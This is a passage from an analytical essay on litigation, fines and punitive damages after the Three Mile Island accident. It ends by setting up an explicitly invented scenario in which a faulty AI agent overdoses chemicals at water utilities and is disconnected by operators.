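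Three years later the two sides had swapped positions. The defendants asked Rambo to apply her ruling to every plaintiff, and the plaintiffs said it should bind only the ten. Rambo agreed with the defendants. Every plaintiff needed expert evidence of dose, all the expert reports were in, and she thought the remaining cases were bound to fail.

In 1999 the Third Circuit held that the judge could not dismiss the other plaintiffs' cases along with those of the ten. She had combined the cases for convenience, which did not make them one lawsuit. The other plaintiffs had not joined in the argument over dismissal or agreed to the ten's theory that each person had received at least 10 rem. They also had a constitutional right to a jury, which nobody else could lose for them.

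The Third Circuit let the 1,990 plaintiffs argue their own cases, but only with the evidence already in the record. Their lawyers had repeatedly missed deadlines, and Rambo had issued close to a dozen scheduling orders. In October 1995, months after the final deadline for reports on dose, the plaintiffs tried to add reports from ten experts, most of whom they had never named. Rambo eventually refused late reports and fined three of the lawyers $500 each, and the Third Circuit upheld both decisions.

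That left them with little to argue. In 2001 the Third Circuit refused to let them introduce new medical theories, and the trial court then dismissed their claims. In December 2002 the Third Circuit declined to hear their appeal. Lee Swartz, who had represented plaintiffs from the start, told AP he doubted the Supreme Court would take the case. The 1999 ruling had protected their right to be heard separately and delayed the result by three years.

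### Did poor monitoring cost the plaintiffs their case?

The plaintiffs' best complaint was that they had to prove a dose that others were responsible for measuring. The operator ran much of the monitoring network, and residents had no dosimeters. The federal group that estimated the doses admitted that its results depended on "a relatively small number of measurements". When the plaintiff has the burden of proof, every gap in the record helps the defendant, even if the defendant left the gap. A court could address this by requiring the company to disprove exposure wherever its monitoring was inadequate. The same rule could apply to an AI developer that failed to keep logs.

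The official studies were also not fully independent of each other, since most used the same dosimeters. The NRC's inquiry checked the two main dose studies and decided it didn't need to reanalyse the raw data. The body scans began on 10 April, almost two weeks after the accident. They could have found iodine or caesium, but xenon, the main gas released, would have left the body by then.

Still, several kinds of evidence did not depend on the dosimeters. Daniel worked out the size of the release from plant records and the fuel. Milk and food showed very little iodine, and hospitals saw no wave of radiation sickness. Hatch's group, using money from the settlement fund, found that its own model of the plume matched the dosimeter readings well. It is very hard to believe that a plume could have given people 10 rem or more in many different places without showing up in any of this evidence. A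 dose several times the official maximum on some unmonitored hillside is harder to rule out.

Blood tests for lasting chromosome damage might also have substituted for the missing dosimeters. They could have detected doses of roughly 10 rem and above, which covers the whole range in which the plaintiffs might have won, but the plaintiffs started too late to use them.

Better monitoring would therefore probably not have changed the outcome for most of them. Suppose a woman on one of those hillsides received 1 rem, about six times the highest possible dose in any official study, and later developed leukaemia. A dosimeter on her porch would have proved the dose, but she would still have lost because the chance that the accident had caused her illness would have been about 5%.

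## Fear, medical monitoring and risk without injury

The plaintiffs with tumours lost because they could not prove a dose, but most people near the plant had no illness to sue over. They had spent several days believing that a large release of radiation might reach their homes, and some worried about cancer for years. American law offered these residents very little redress for the fear or the danger, which may be most of what the public suffers in a near-catastrophe.

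### Distress after the accident

The Kemeny commission concluded in 1979 that the accident's main health effect was mental distress. It was worst among parents of preschool children and people within five miles of the plant, and for most people it soon passed. The earliest survey in *Mental Health Consequences of the Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, and Fukushima Nuclear Disasters*, a 2021 review, found that residents' demoralisation eased between the first and second months, but later results were inconsistent.

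Some people stayed under stress for longer. Andrew Baum and colleagues, in *Emotional, Behavioral, and Physiological Effects of Chronic Stress at Three Mile Island* (1983), compared 38 people living within five miles of the plant with 32 living near an undamaged nuclear plant, 24 near a coal plant and 27 near no power plant. More than a year after the accident, the Three Mile Island group reported more symptoms than the others, did worse on tasks that needed concentration and had more stress hormones in their urine. The symptoms were generally too mild to count as a psychiatric illness.

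That was a small sample, and comparisons between places can mislead. In another study in the review, the comparison group was women living near a nuclear plant in western Pennsylvania that had had no accident. They also became more distressed over the following years, which the review attributes to layoffs that had put their husbands out of work. A lawyer who blamed the accident for a client's anxiety in 1982 would have had to rule out local economic causes.

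Distress also faded with time after the much larger release at Fukushima. Tsutsui, Ujiie and colleagues (2020), in *Five-year post-disaster mental changes*, surveyed 18,741 mothers in lightly contaminated areas from 2011 to 2015 and found that symptoms were highest in the first year.

### The residents who tried to stop the restart

The best-known ruling on fear of Three Mile Island came from a dispute over restarting the plant's undamaged reactor, which the NRC had ordered to stay shut after the accident. People Against Nuclear Energy (PANE), an association of Harrisburg-area residents, argued that a restart would cause severe psychological harm. Its members described anxiety, helplessness, skin rashes and aggravated ulcers. They also said teachers, doctors and businesses would avoid the area.

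PANE relied mainly on the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major decisions before making them. The NRC refused to hear PANE's evidence. In January 1982 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the residents in *People Against Nuclear Energy v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. The court also blocked the restart until the NRC studied psychological stress, according to Three Mile Island Alert.

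The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in April 1983, in *Metropolitan Edison Co. v. PANE*. Everyone agreed that health could include psychological health, but Justice Rehnquist read the statute as covering only harm that follows closely from a change in the physical environment. The NRC had studied the low-level radiation, fog and warming of the river that a restart would cause. A restart would also create a risk of an accident, residents would perceive that risk, and the perception would make them ill. Rehnquist thought this chain was too long because a risk is "by definition, unrealized in the physical world".

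Rehnquist also had practical objections. He argued that residents' relatives in other states might fall ill from worry too, and that agencies would need psychiatric expertise and could hardly tell people who feared an accident from people who simply disliked the decision. He compared PANE's members to neighbours of a planned jail who fear crime, and said that such disagreements belonged in politics.

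PANE was not suing for damages, and the Court said the statute concerns future decisions and provides no remedy for past accidents. Rehnquist compared his test to the tort rule that a cause must not be too remote, but noted in a footnote that an effect too remote for an environmental study might still justify damages, and vice versa. A family suing over the events of March 1979 would have had a shorter causal chain to prove, because a real meltdown had frightened them. But the court would still have faced the difficulty Rehnquist raised of telling genuine distress from other grievances.

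### Distress claims in the damages suits

In November 1979 three women testified in support of the proposed class action for illness and distress. The first was in early pregnancy during the accident. She had an abortion because she feared for the fetus, and had gynaecological problems afterwards. The second said that she and her children had headaches, nausea and diarrhoea more often than before. The third ran a boarding kennel seven miles from the plant. She had ten dogs when the accident began and soon had 19, because customers left their pets with her as they fled. She had no way to move the dogs or her goats. Her blood pressure rose, and her heart raced all weekend. None of the plaintiffs said that radiation itself had caused an injury they could already detect.

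Rambo refused to certify the class in 1980 because each plaintiff would have to prove separately what had caused their symptoms. The plaintiffs argued that radiation passing through the body was a physical impact, which might have exempted them from the usual limits on distress claims. Rambo did not decide that point because the claims would have required individual proof either way. People could still sue individually, but few lawyers would take a single family's case over symptoms such as headaches.

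She did allow a class action on whether residents should receive money for medical monitoring, meaning regular tests to catch a disease early. People in the same area would need the same evidence about how much radiation had reached them. No later ruling appears to have answered the question. The Three Mile Island Public Health Fund was only a partial substitute. Its terms, which the fund reprinted in 1984, allowed public education "to reduce stress" but did not mention check-ups for individuals. Pennsylvania also kept a registry of more than 30,000 people within five miles of the plant for 18 years, according to the American Nuclear Society's *No Radiological Health Effects at TMI*. The registry ended in 1997 without any sign of unusual health trends.

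Some people with distress claims may have received money in the early injury settlements, but no reported decision in the litigation awards anyone damages for fear alone.

### What tort law pays for before anyone is ill

Pennsylvania's courts once allowed distress claims only if something had physically struck the plaintiff. They dropped that rule in *Niederman v. Brodsky* (1970), in which a father had a heart attack after a car skidded onto a pavement and hit his son, who was standing beside him. People who were in immediate danger of being hit and feared for their own safety could now claim for the physical effects of the fright.

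The kennel owner's racing heart might have counted as a physical effect, but she would have had trouble showing that she was in immediate danger. The rule suits cases where a few people are in the path of a car. Whether people seven miles from a reactor were in immediate danger depends on how close the containment came to failing, which nobody has reliably measured.

People who fear cancer after an exposure face a stricter rule. In *Metro-North v. Buckley* (1997), the US Supreme Court held that a pipefitter whose work in railway tunnels had regularly covered him in asbestos could not recover damages for his fear of cancer until he had symptoms. His experts put his added risk of dying from an asbestos-related disease at between 1% and 5%. The ruling applied the federal law on railway injuries. In *Norfolk & Western v. Ayers* (2003), the Court let railway workers who already had asbestosis,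 a scarring of the lungs, also claim for their fear of cancer.

Pennsylvania law developed similarly. In 1988 a federal court there thought that people exposed to hazardous substances might recover damages for distress, because they had probably suffered physical effects too small to detect, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Merry v. Westinghouse Elec. Corp*. But in *Simmons v. Pacor* (1996), the state's highest court ruled that workers with thickened lung linings and no symptoms could not recover damages for their fear or increased risk of cancer, though they could claim the cost of medical monitoring.

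The Pennsylvania Supreme Court explained the difference between suing for increased risk and suing for medical monitoring in *Redland Soccer v. Department of Army* (1997). Children had played soccer for five years on a former army landfill about five miles south of Harrisburg, and tests then found toxic chemicals in the ground. Plaintiffs who sue for increased risk seek damages for a future illness, reduced to reflect the chance that it will never happen, whereas those who sue for monitoring seek only the cost of tests, which a jury can work out without guessing who will fall ill.

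The court set a seven-part test for monitoring. The table applies it to someone who received the highest dose that Pennsylvania's health department thought possible, 165 millirem.

| What the plaintiff must prove | A Three Mile Island neighbour |
|---|---|
| Exposure above normal background levels | Arguable: the dose is less than half of what an average American receives in a year |
| A substance known to be hazardous | Yes |
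| Negligence by the defendant | Yes, given the defendants' concession on radiation limits |
| A significantly increased risk of serious latent disease | Very unlikely: the dose raises cancer risk by less than 1% of its usual level |
| A test that can find the disease early | For some cancers |
| Different monitoring from what doctors would otherwise recommend | Unlikely |
| A reasonable scientific need for that monitoring | Unlikely |

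People have failed the fourth requirement even with much stronger evidence of exposure. James Zimmerman had lived within a mile of a beryllium factory in Reading, Pennsylvania, for seven years. Beryllium dust can scar the lungs. Air samples from the surrounding community averaged about 775 times the state's background level, above the federal limit for outdoor air. But his immune system had not become sensitised to the metal, which is the first step towards the disease. In *Sheridan v. NGK Metals Corporation* (2010), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit upheld the dismissal of his monitoring claim.

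States still disagree about whether people who are not ill can sue for medical monitoring. Vermont passed a law in 2022 that allows some of these claims, while New Hampshire's highest court rejected them in 2023 in a case about industrial chemicals in drinking water.

If courts treated increased risk as an injury in itself, plaintiffs would not need to have received a high dose, but the payments would be tiny. On the official estimate of 0.7 extra cancer deaths among two million people, and at $5 million in damages for each death, the average person's added risk is worth $1.75. The family of someone who did die of cancer because of the accident would also receive about $1.75, unless the family could sue again later.

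These rules all concern a risk that remains after an exposure. The danger that the containment would break ended when the plant became stable in April 1979. Doctors cannot test for that danger, and a release that never happened cannot cause illness later.

### The Price-Anderson Act and injuries nobody can feel

Since 1988 people suing over radiation have faced another obstacle in the Price-Anderson Act, which defines a nuclear incident as an event that causes bodily injury, sickness, disease or death, or that damages property or prevents its use. *In re Berg Litigation* (2002) involved people exposed to radiation from the Hanford nuclear site in Washington State who sued for distress and medical monitoring although they were not ill. State law allowed distress claims without physical injury, but the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit held that the federal definition excluded them.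 Congress had meant the definition to match standard nuclear insurance policies, which did not cover purely emotional injuries.

Eisenberg (2009), in *Subcellular Damage*, describes a suit by fourteen workers after a company left radioactive caesium on a drilling rig where they later worked. They argued that damage to their cells and DNA was a bodily injury under the Act. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit rejected the argument in *Dumontier v. Schlumberger Technology Corp* (2008). Chief Judge Kozinski observed that thinking and fear also change the body. He wrote that if exceeding the public dose limit counted as an injury, the Act would become "an unlocked cash register".

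The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit (2009) likewise rejected claims for medical monitoring from people in Colorado who had no symptoms. The Sixth Circuit instead considers whether state law treats cell damage as bodily injury, so the outcome can depend on where the accident happens.

A frightened resident cannot avoid the definition by suing under state law, because the Third Circuit held in the Three Mile Island litigation in 1991 that a claim from a nuclear incident is compensable under the Act or not at all. The defendants in *Berg* accepted that people who had also suffered physical injury or property damage could claim for distress. So if drifting gas made a house temporarily unusable, its owners might be able to claim for their fear too, though VanArtsdalen left open in 1983 whether such an intrusion counts as property damage.

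### Unrealised risk in federal court

In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that a risk that never materialised is not, by itself, the concrete harm a plaintiff needs to seek damages in federal court. TransUnion, a credit bureau, had wrongly marked 8,185 people in its files as possible matches for names on a government list that included terrorists and drug traffickers. It had sent reports on 1,853 of them to other businesses. The Court let those people sue over the false label, but not the other 6,332, whose files had stayed inside the company.

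Justice Kavanaugh gave the example of a woman who drives home a quarter of a mile ahead of a reckless driver. If she arrives safely, she has no grounds to sue. The residents around Three Mile Island were in much the same position after the containment held.

But under the ruling, some people who live through a near-catastrophe may still sue. They may ask a court to stop an imminent and substantial danger. They may also seek damages if exposure to the risk caused a separate harm, though the majority did not decide whether distress counts. In *Clemens v. ExecuPharm* (2022), the Third Circuit let a woman seek damages after hackers posted her stolen data online, because the risk of identity theft had already caused her distress and led her to spend time and money.

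Under that approach, a family that paid for a motel in 1979 would have had a concrete harm, and parents who stayed home and lay awake worrying would have had an arguable one. Someone who was not worried at the time, and learned only years later how much of the core had melted, would have had none. The rule binds only federal courts, so a state court could still hear that person's claim if state law allowed it. In a nuclear case, the Price-Anderson definition would still be an obstacle.

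### Arguments for and against paying for danger

The best argument for compensating people who were endangered but not injured is deterrence, particularly where the law caps liability. Suppose containment fails in one of every 100 meltdowns, and each failure causes $15 billion of harm. If operators paid $150 million after each of the 99 contained meltdowns, they would pay nearly $15 billion in all. Under the 1979 cap, the failure would add only $560 million, so the total would roughly match the harm. Without a cap, they would also pay $15 billion for the failure, bringing the total to about twice the harm.

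At Three Mile Island, $150 million split among the two million people within 50 miles would have been $75 each. That figure assumes a 1 in 100 chance of failure. If the chance was 1 in 1,000, the right figure was $7.50, and if it was 1 in 10, $750. A court in 1981 had no good way to tell which was right. A fine would deter an operator just as well, and no one would have to find everyone who had been in danger.

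Fairness is a second argument, since the plant's neighbours bore a danger that most of its customers did not. They bore it every day the reactor ran, so a yearly payment or a discount on electricity would fit this argument better than a payment only after an accident, which would have left out people who moved away the month before.

Latent disease gives a stronger reason to act early. *Toxic Torts-Evidence-Third Circuit Recognizes Medical Monitoring Tort* (1992) lists the delay before illness among the main obstacles for people suing over toxic exposure. By the time a tumour appears, the evidence of exposure may be gone. Prompt blood tests for chromosome damage would have been worth paying for in 1979 even if nobody had needed years of monitoring afterwards.

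The main objection to medical monitoring awards is the number of possible claimants. In one case before the West Virginia Supreme Court of Appeals, a class of about 270,000 smokers sought monitoring. The pipefitter in *Metro-North* wanted $950 a year for 36 years of check-ups, or $34,200 in total. The same programme for the 34,000 people within five miles of Three Mile Island would have cost about $1.2 billion, or a little over $500 million at 1979 prices. That would have used up almost all of the $560 million fund before most radiation-induced tumours could have appeared. Rambo noted in 1980 that the Act let a court reserve money for illnesses discovered later. A reserve would have protected people who fell ill, but it would have left less for monitoring.

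Several days of fear also have no obvious price. Courts could examine each person's symptoms, as Rambo thought she would have to, or set a flat rate, as the insurers did for evacuation costs. Paying $1,000 to each of the 144,000 people who left would have cost $144 million, about twice what the insurers spent on the whole accident. It would also have excluded frightened people who stayed because they had animals to look after or nowhere to go.

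## Prior warnings, punitive damages and prosecution

The law gave the plant's neighbours little compensation for the danger, so punishment was the other way to make that danger expensive. The grounds for punishment were substantial. A valve had stuck open in much the same way at an Ohio plant eighteen months earlier, and an engineer at the company that designed both reactors had warned about what could happen if it stuck again. Operators at Three Mile Island had also falsified leak tests in the months before the accident. Yet the fines were small, and no court awarded punitive damages.

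### The warning from Davis-Besse

On 24 September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio that Babcock & Wilcox had also designed. As at Three Mile Island, the operators cut off the emergency water. The consequences were much milder because the reactor was running at 9% of capacity. Three Mile Island's was at 97%, according to GPU's allegations in *General Public Utilities Corp. v. United States* (1982), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania.

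Engineers at Babcock & Wilcox understood what had happened. The Kemeny commission, formally the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, traced their warnings through the company. Joseph Kelly wrote a memo in November 1977 proposing clearer instructions on when operators could shut off emergency cooling. In February 1978 his colleague Bert Dunn wrote that the same mistake at full power could well have uncovered the core, and he urged the company to tell its customers. Others at Babcock & Wilcox worried that the new instruction might let the cooling circuit fill completely with water, and they still had not settled the question when the accident happened in March 1979. The operators at Three Mile Island cut the flow of emergency cooling water because they also worried about filling the circuit.

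A warning like this can support a claim for punitive damages, which require at least recklessness. A company that foresees a mistake and does nothing may be reckless rather than just careless. Dunn had identified the particular mistake and wanted the company to write to its customers about it. That could have made it harder for Babcock & Wilcox to argue that every large engineering firm has files full of worried memos, and that people remember this one only because of what followed.

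### How operators falsified the leak tests

The second kind of misconduct took place at Three Mile Island itself. Every reactor's cooling circuit leaks a little. The plant's licence required a leak test at least every 72 hours, and the operators had to begin shutting the reactor down if more than one gallon a minute was escaping from an unidentified source. They calculated the leak by comparing the water they had added to the circuit with the water they could account for.

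*Three Mile Island Nuclear Generating Station Unit 2* (Hayes, 1984), a report by the NRC's head of investigations, describes how operators evaded the limit. Some added water to a supply tank during the test without recording it, which made the leak seem smaller. Others added hydrogen to the tank, which could also distort the result. At least four operators admitted falsifying tests. Several also said they routinely threw away results above the limit and that their supervisors knew.

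On 22 May 1979, less than two months after the accident, one of the four, Harold Hartman, told NRC investigators about the tests. He repeated his account in two more interviews that year, but nobody followed it up until he appeared on television in March 1980. The NRC then began interviewing the other operators, who stopped cooperating on 10 April. Later that month, the NRC handed the case to the Justice Department.

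The false tests had some connection with the accident, though how much is uncertain. If the operators had reported the leaks honestly, they might have had to shut the reactor down before 28 March. According to ABA Journal's *Feb. 29, 1984*, an NRC engineer found Hartman's evidence believable and thought it described "an important factor which affected the course of the accident". Leaking valves had also kept the pipe below the relief valve hot for some time. When the relief valve stuck open, the operators could have recognized the problem from the pipe's high temperature, but they had grown used to high readings.

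### GPU's suits against its supplier and its regulator

GPU sued Babcock & Wilcox in March 1980, alleging that the designer had known about Davis-Besse and still completed the Three Mile Island reactor with a defective valve. It first asked for $500 million, but the claim had grown to $4 billion by the time the trial began in November 1982.

GPU and Babcock & Wilcox settled in January 1983, less than three months into the trial. Babcock & Wilcox agreed to give GPU rebates of up to $37 million on equipment and services over ten years, which GPU said it would spend on the cleanup, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Three Mile Island suit resolved out of court* (1983). The maximum was less than 1% of the $4 billion claim. The rebates were worth less than $37 million in cash because GPU had to keep buying from Babcock & Wilcox to collect them. If they came in equal yearly amounts and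 money earned 10% a year, they were worth about $23 million in 1983.

GPU's own conduct probably helps to explain the small sum, because a jury that heard about it might have put much of the blame on GPU. The legal magazine *The American Lawyer* wrote that GPU came out of the trial looking at least as bad as the power company in *The China Syndrome*, a film about a reactor accident. A passage from the magazine, reproduced in Three Mile Island Alert's *Three Mile Island Falsified Reactor Coolant Leak Rates*, lists the false leak tests, a training supervisor who was still studying for his own operator's licence, and an operations chief who had someone else take his licensing exam.

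GPU's suit was also the only real chance to make Babcock & Wilcox pay for ignoring its engineers, because the Price-Anderson fund would have covered any claims by residents. The pressure on the supplier therefore came from the damage inside the plant, not from the danger outside it. If the operators had reopened the water supply in time to save the core, GPU would have had much less to sue for.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Federal Tort Claim of General Public Utilities Corp., et al* (1981) records that GPU claimed a little over $4 billion from the NRC. GPU complained that the NRC had failed to pass on what it knew about Davis-Besse. The NRC warned plant owners of serious hazards by bulletin, which required a reply and could order them to act, and of lesser ones by circular, which required no reply or action. After Davis-Besse it sent neither, and GPU received only a routine event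 report in January 1978, a month before the NRC licensed Three Mile Island's second reactor.

In November 1982 the trial judge, E. Mac Troutman, let the claim proceed. He thought the NRC owed the industry a duty to monitor hazards and warn of them. He pointed to a 1974 Senate report that found that valves were the components most often involved in abnormal events at reactors, and that a valve failure could be catastrophic. Congress had wanted the NRC to circulate news of such defects partly to benefit electricity companies.

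The Third Circuit reversed him in *General Public Utilities Corporation v. United States of America* (1984). The federal government generally allows people to sue it for negligence, but not over a "discretionary function", meaning a decision that Congress has left to an agency's judgement. The statute required the NRC to report an event that it "determines is significant" for safety. The NRC therefore had to judge how significant Davis-Besse was, which meant weighing technical evidence and deciding how to use a limited staff. The court assumed for the sake of argument that the NRC had been negligent, but held that this made no difference, because the exception applies even when an agency abuses its discretion.

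GPU also said the NRC should never have approved the design. Babcock & Wilcox's safety analysis had generally considered small breaks of about five square inches, but the relief valve's opening was about one square inch. The court answered that it was also up to the NRC to decide how much analysis to demand.

The rule is reasonable, because without it courts would second-guess every inspection, and an agency that feared lawsuits might issue too many warnings. But it also meant that the one body receiving reports from every plant was not liable for failing to connect them. GPU was an unsympathetic plaintiff, since it had received the event report and was responsible for running its plant safely. The exception would also have blocked a similar claim by the neighbours, who had received no report.

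### Fines and a guilty plea

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Briefing on Proposed Enforcement Action Re TMI* (1979) records a closed meeting at which Victor Stello, the NRC's enforcement chief, explained the $155,000 fine for the accident to the commissioners. He was most struck by the failure to close a block valve, which could stop the flow if the relief valve on the same line leaked. A procedure already in force required the valve to be closed, and he said that closing it would have prevented the accident. He charged the company $5,000 for each day it had left the valve open.

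However, fines reached the $25,000 monthly cap after five days, so a violation could continue for the rest of the month without a further fine. After the company contested the charges, the NRC withdrew three of them, which reduced the uncapped total to $717,000. The fine stayed at $155,000 because the cap had already reduced it below that total, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1980) told the company in its final letter.

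By February 1979, the month before the accident, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had already asked Congress to raise the maximum fine from $5,000 to $100,000 per violation, and the cap on total fines within 30 days to $300,000. The congressional audit office supported the higher fines but objected that the cap was still too low (GAO, 1979).

In November 1983 a federal grand jury indicted Metropolitan Edison, the GPU subsidiary that had run the plant, on eleven counts. Five were for violating its licence, five for violating NRC regulations and one for making false statements, according to NZPA's *Three Mile Island company accused*. The prosecutor said the crimes had begun by October 1978 and continued until the accident.

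The company made a plea deal at the end of February 1984. It pleaded guilty to one count and no contest to six others, and Rambo accepted the pleas on 1 March, according to the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Pennsylvania's *United States v. Metropolitan Edison Co* (1984). The company paid a $45,000 fine and put $1 million into a fund for emergency planning near the plant. The no-contest pleas also helped the company because plaintiffs in a civil case can use a guilty plea as an admission of guilt but generally cannot use a no-contest plea that way.

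As part of the deal, the prosecutor told the court that a number of Metropolitan Edison employees had taken part in the crimes, but that there was no evidence against any director or officer of GPU Nuclear, GPU's new subsidiary that would run the undamaged reactor. A lawyer for the Union of Concerned Scientists called the plea an "orchestrated and very cleverly conceived strategy" to keep the case from delaying the restart.

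A federal court convicted one manager, former operations supervisor James Floyd, in November 1984 for cheating on licensing exams in 1979. The NRC had already fined GPU $140,000 for false statements about Floyd's qualifications, according to Three Mile Island Alert. The NRC seems to have imposed no fine of its own for the leak tests.

The three fines on the companies came to $340,000, about 0.05% of what the ruined reactor had cost to build. The NRC imposed a far heavier sanction through its power over the operating licence. In July 1979 it ordered the undamaged reactor to stay shut, and it lifted the order only in May 1985. Appeals against that decision delayed the restart until October. The NRC had expected 60 days of hearings on a restart, but there were 155, according to the Third Circuit's *In Re Three Mile Island Alert, Inc* (1985). The people who had operated the damaged reactor also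 needed the NRC's approval to take responsible jobs at the other one.

A rough calculation shows the difference in scale. A reactor of about 800 megawatts that runs 70% of the time generates about 4.9 billion kilowatt-hours a year. If replacement power cost GPU just one cent more per kilowatt-hour, the NRC's order cost about $49 million a year, or roughly $290 million by May 1985. But the NRC meant the shutdown to protect the public and did not base its length on anyone's guilt. GPU also may not have borne this cost, since utilities can often pass it on to their customers.

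Prosecutors and regulators don't need an injured plaintiff, and they have since imposed much larger penalties for a nuclear near miss that injured nobody. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, the same Ohio plant, found severe corrosion in the lid of the reactor vessel before it gave way. The NRC fined the owner $5.45 million in 2005 for running the reactor in that condition, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #28*. The owner also agreed to pay $28 million in penalties, restitution and community projects to avoid prosecution for misleading the NRC, according to Corporate Crime Reporter.

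### Why punitive damages were available but nobody won them

The injury plaintiffs based their claim for punitive damages mainly on the faulty equipment and the false leak tests. They said that GPU and Metropolitan Edison had known about problems with the plant's equipment and design and had recklessly ignored them. The companies' conduct before the accident would have mattered more to this claim than to any other part of the civil litigation, because the 1995 duty ruling based breach only on the radiation released.

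The defendants argued that federal law barred punitive damages. Their main obstacle was *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), the case of the worker contaminated with plutonium. A jury had awarded her estate $505,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages. The Supreme Court acknowledged tension between such awards and federal control of nuclear safety, but it required the company to show that Congress had meant to rule them out. It saw no conflict in making a company pay both a federal fine and punitive damages for the same accident.

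Rambo, of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Pennsylvania, followed *Silkwood* in 1985 and again in February 1994. In the later opinion, she wrote that Congress had rewritten much of the Price-Anderson Act in 1988 without overturning *Silkwood*. McKee agreed in the 1995 punitive damages ruling. The Act covers "any legal liability" from a nuclear incident, and its listed exceptions do not include punitive damages. He also found that a House committee had considered barring the use of the insurance funds for punitive awards but dropped the idea, partly because it might have exposed companies to unlimited liability.

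The 1988 amendments forbade punitive damages where the federal government has agreed to cover the defendant's liability, because Congress did not want taxpayers to pay for a company's punishment. The ban was not retroactive, so it could not affect the Three Mile Island cases. It rules out all punitive damages against contractors that the Energy Department indemnifies. A Senate committee explained that for ordinary power plants, the ban would apply only if an award forced the government to pay because private insurance and the industry's assessments had run out.

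On that reading, a power company could face punitive damages after a contained accident but avoid them after a disaster that used up the private money. That is odd if the aim is to deter disasters, but it helps anyone seeking to punish a near-catastrophe, because the losses usually stay within the insurance.

The defendants had a better argument about who would pay. Punitive damages are meant to punish the wrongdoer, but here the money might have come from the insurance pools or from assessments on every reactor owner in the country. McKee acknowledged that with such assessments "no one facility would be penalized more than another". He did not think this conflicted with Pennsylvania law, but a penalty that GPU shared equally with its most careful competitors would have done little to deter GPU. He also worried that early punitive awards could use up money that injured people needed. He said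 the trial judge could put compensation first and limit or refuse punitive damages if the fund ran short.

None of this affected the outcome, because Rambo had decided in December 1982 to address compensation before punitive damages. In *Kirkbride v. Lisbon Contractors* (1989), Pennsylvania's highest court said that punitive damages are only one element of a valid claim and cannot stand alone. The injury claims failed for lack of proof of dose, so the punitive claims failed too, and no jury decided whether the company had been reckless.

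The evacuees had much stronger evidence that the accident had caused them losses, though the economic loss rule made their claims legally doubtful. They settled in 1981, more than two years before the indictment. If one of those families had taken a valid claim to trial after the guilty plea, it would have had a far stronger case for punitive damages than the people with tumours had.

### How much a jury could have awarded

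The US Constitution would also have limited the punitive damages that a plaintiff with a valid claim could collect. The Supreme Court holds that a grossly excessive punitive award deprives the defendant of property without due process of law. The Court developed most of its rules on excessive awards after the early Three Mile Island rulings, and those rules leave courts some room to consider a disaster that never happened when they assess an award.

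The most helpful case for plaintiffs is *TXO Production Corp. v. Alliance Resources* (1993). An oil company had used a worthless deed to try to force its partner to accept lower royalties. The partner spent $19,000 on lawyers to defeat the scheme, and a jury awarded $10 million in punitive damages, 526 times as much. The Supreme Court upheld the award. Justice Stevens's lead opinion compared it with the millions of dollars the partner would have lost if the scheme had worked. He also gave the example of a man who fires wildly into a crowd and breaks only a $10 pair of glasses. A jury could reasonably award punitive damages far out of proportion to the $10 loss, because the man avoided killing someone only by luck.

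An operator whose containment holds is comparable to a gunman who misses, but later cases narrowed the rule. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), an insurer had refused to settle a claim over a car crash, and the Court overturned a $145 million punitive award to a couple who had received $1 million in compensation. It said few awards above a single-digit ratio of punitive to compensatory damages would be constitutional, and one to one might be the limit when compensation was already substantial. It allowed higher ratios where especially bad conduct had caused only a small economic loss. Juries also could not punish a company for misconduct unrelated to the plaintiff's harm, so people suing over Three Mile Island would have had to show that the false leak tests contributed to the accident.

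*Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) concerned a jury's award of $79.5 million in punitive damages to a smoker's widow, nearly a hundred times her compensation. The Supreme Court held that a jury may consider the danger to other people when deciding how blameworthy the conduct was, but may not punish the defendant for harming people who are not part of the case. It added that the potential harm in *TXO* meant potential harm to the plaintiff. Under this ruling, one family could not ask a jury to base punitive damages on the $15 billion that a failed containment might have cost the whole region.

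An example shows how much depends on potential harm. Suppose a family spent $300 on its evacuation, roughly what the 1979 survey implies for three people, and could legally recover it. Suppose also that containment had a 1 in 100 chance of failing, and that failure would have cost the family $300,000 in property and illness. The potential harm is then $300,000 if the court counts it in full, or $3,000 if it discounts for probability. The last column assumes 50,000 such families, whose potential losses total $15 billion.

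| Harm the court counts | Harm per family | Award at 1 to 1 | Award at 9 to 1 | Total at 1 to 1, for 50,000 families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual loss only | $300 | $300 | $2,700 | $15 million |
| Actual loss plus discounted potential harm | $3,300 | $3,300 | $29,700 | $165 million |
| Actual loss plus full potential harm | $300,300 | $300,300 | $2.7 million | $15 billion |

None of these three cases settles which of the last two rows is right. The oil company in *TXO* was trying to cause the larger loss, so it made sense to count that loss in full. An operator doesn't want its containment to fail, and counting a 1-in-100 disaster in full would punish the operator as though the disaster had been certain. Discounting also gives a sensible total. At one to one, $165 million is close to the $150 million that operators would have to pay after each contained meltdown for their payments to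 match the expected harm. A ratio of nine to one would bring the total to about $1.5 billion, well over the Act's $560 million cap in 1979.

The total also depends on how many families can sue. Each may rely only on the potential harm to itself, so a single plaintiff would get $3,300 at a one-to-one ratio, even though the operator had endangered all 50,000 families. A family that stayed at home and spent nothing might have no valid claim, and therefore no punitive damages, although it had been in at least as much danger.

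Low fines also make a large punitive award harder to defend. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), the Supreme Court told judges to compare a punitive award with the civil penalties for similar misconduct. GPU's lawyers could have pointed out that the NRC's fine for the accident was $155,000, the most the law allowed.

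## How the same claims would fare after a contained AI incident

Suppose six water utilities use the same AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with little supervision, to run their pumps and set their chemical doses. After an overnight update, a fault makes the agent set the dose of sodium hydroxide far too high. Utilities add small amounts of this caustic chemical to make water less acidic. Alarms sound, and operators disconnect the agent within twenty minutes. Officials tell 400,000 people not to drink the water. Three days later, tests show that no contaminated water left the plants.

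The case and the losses in the table, which total $25 million, are invented. The losses are based on each resident spending $5 a day on bottled water and 1,500 businesses losing $6,000 each.

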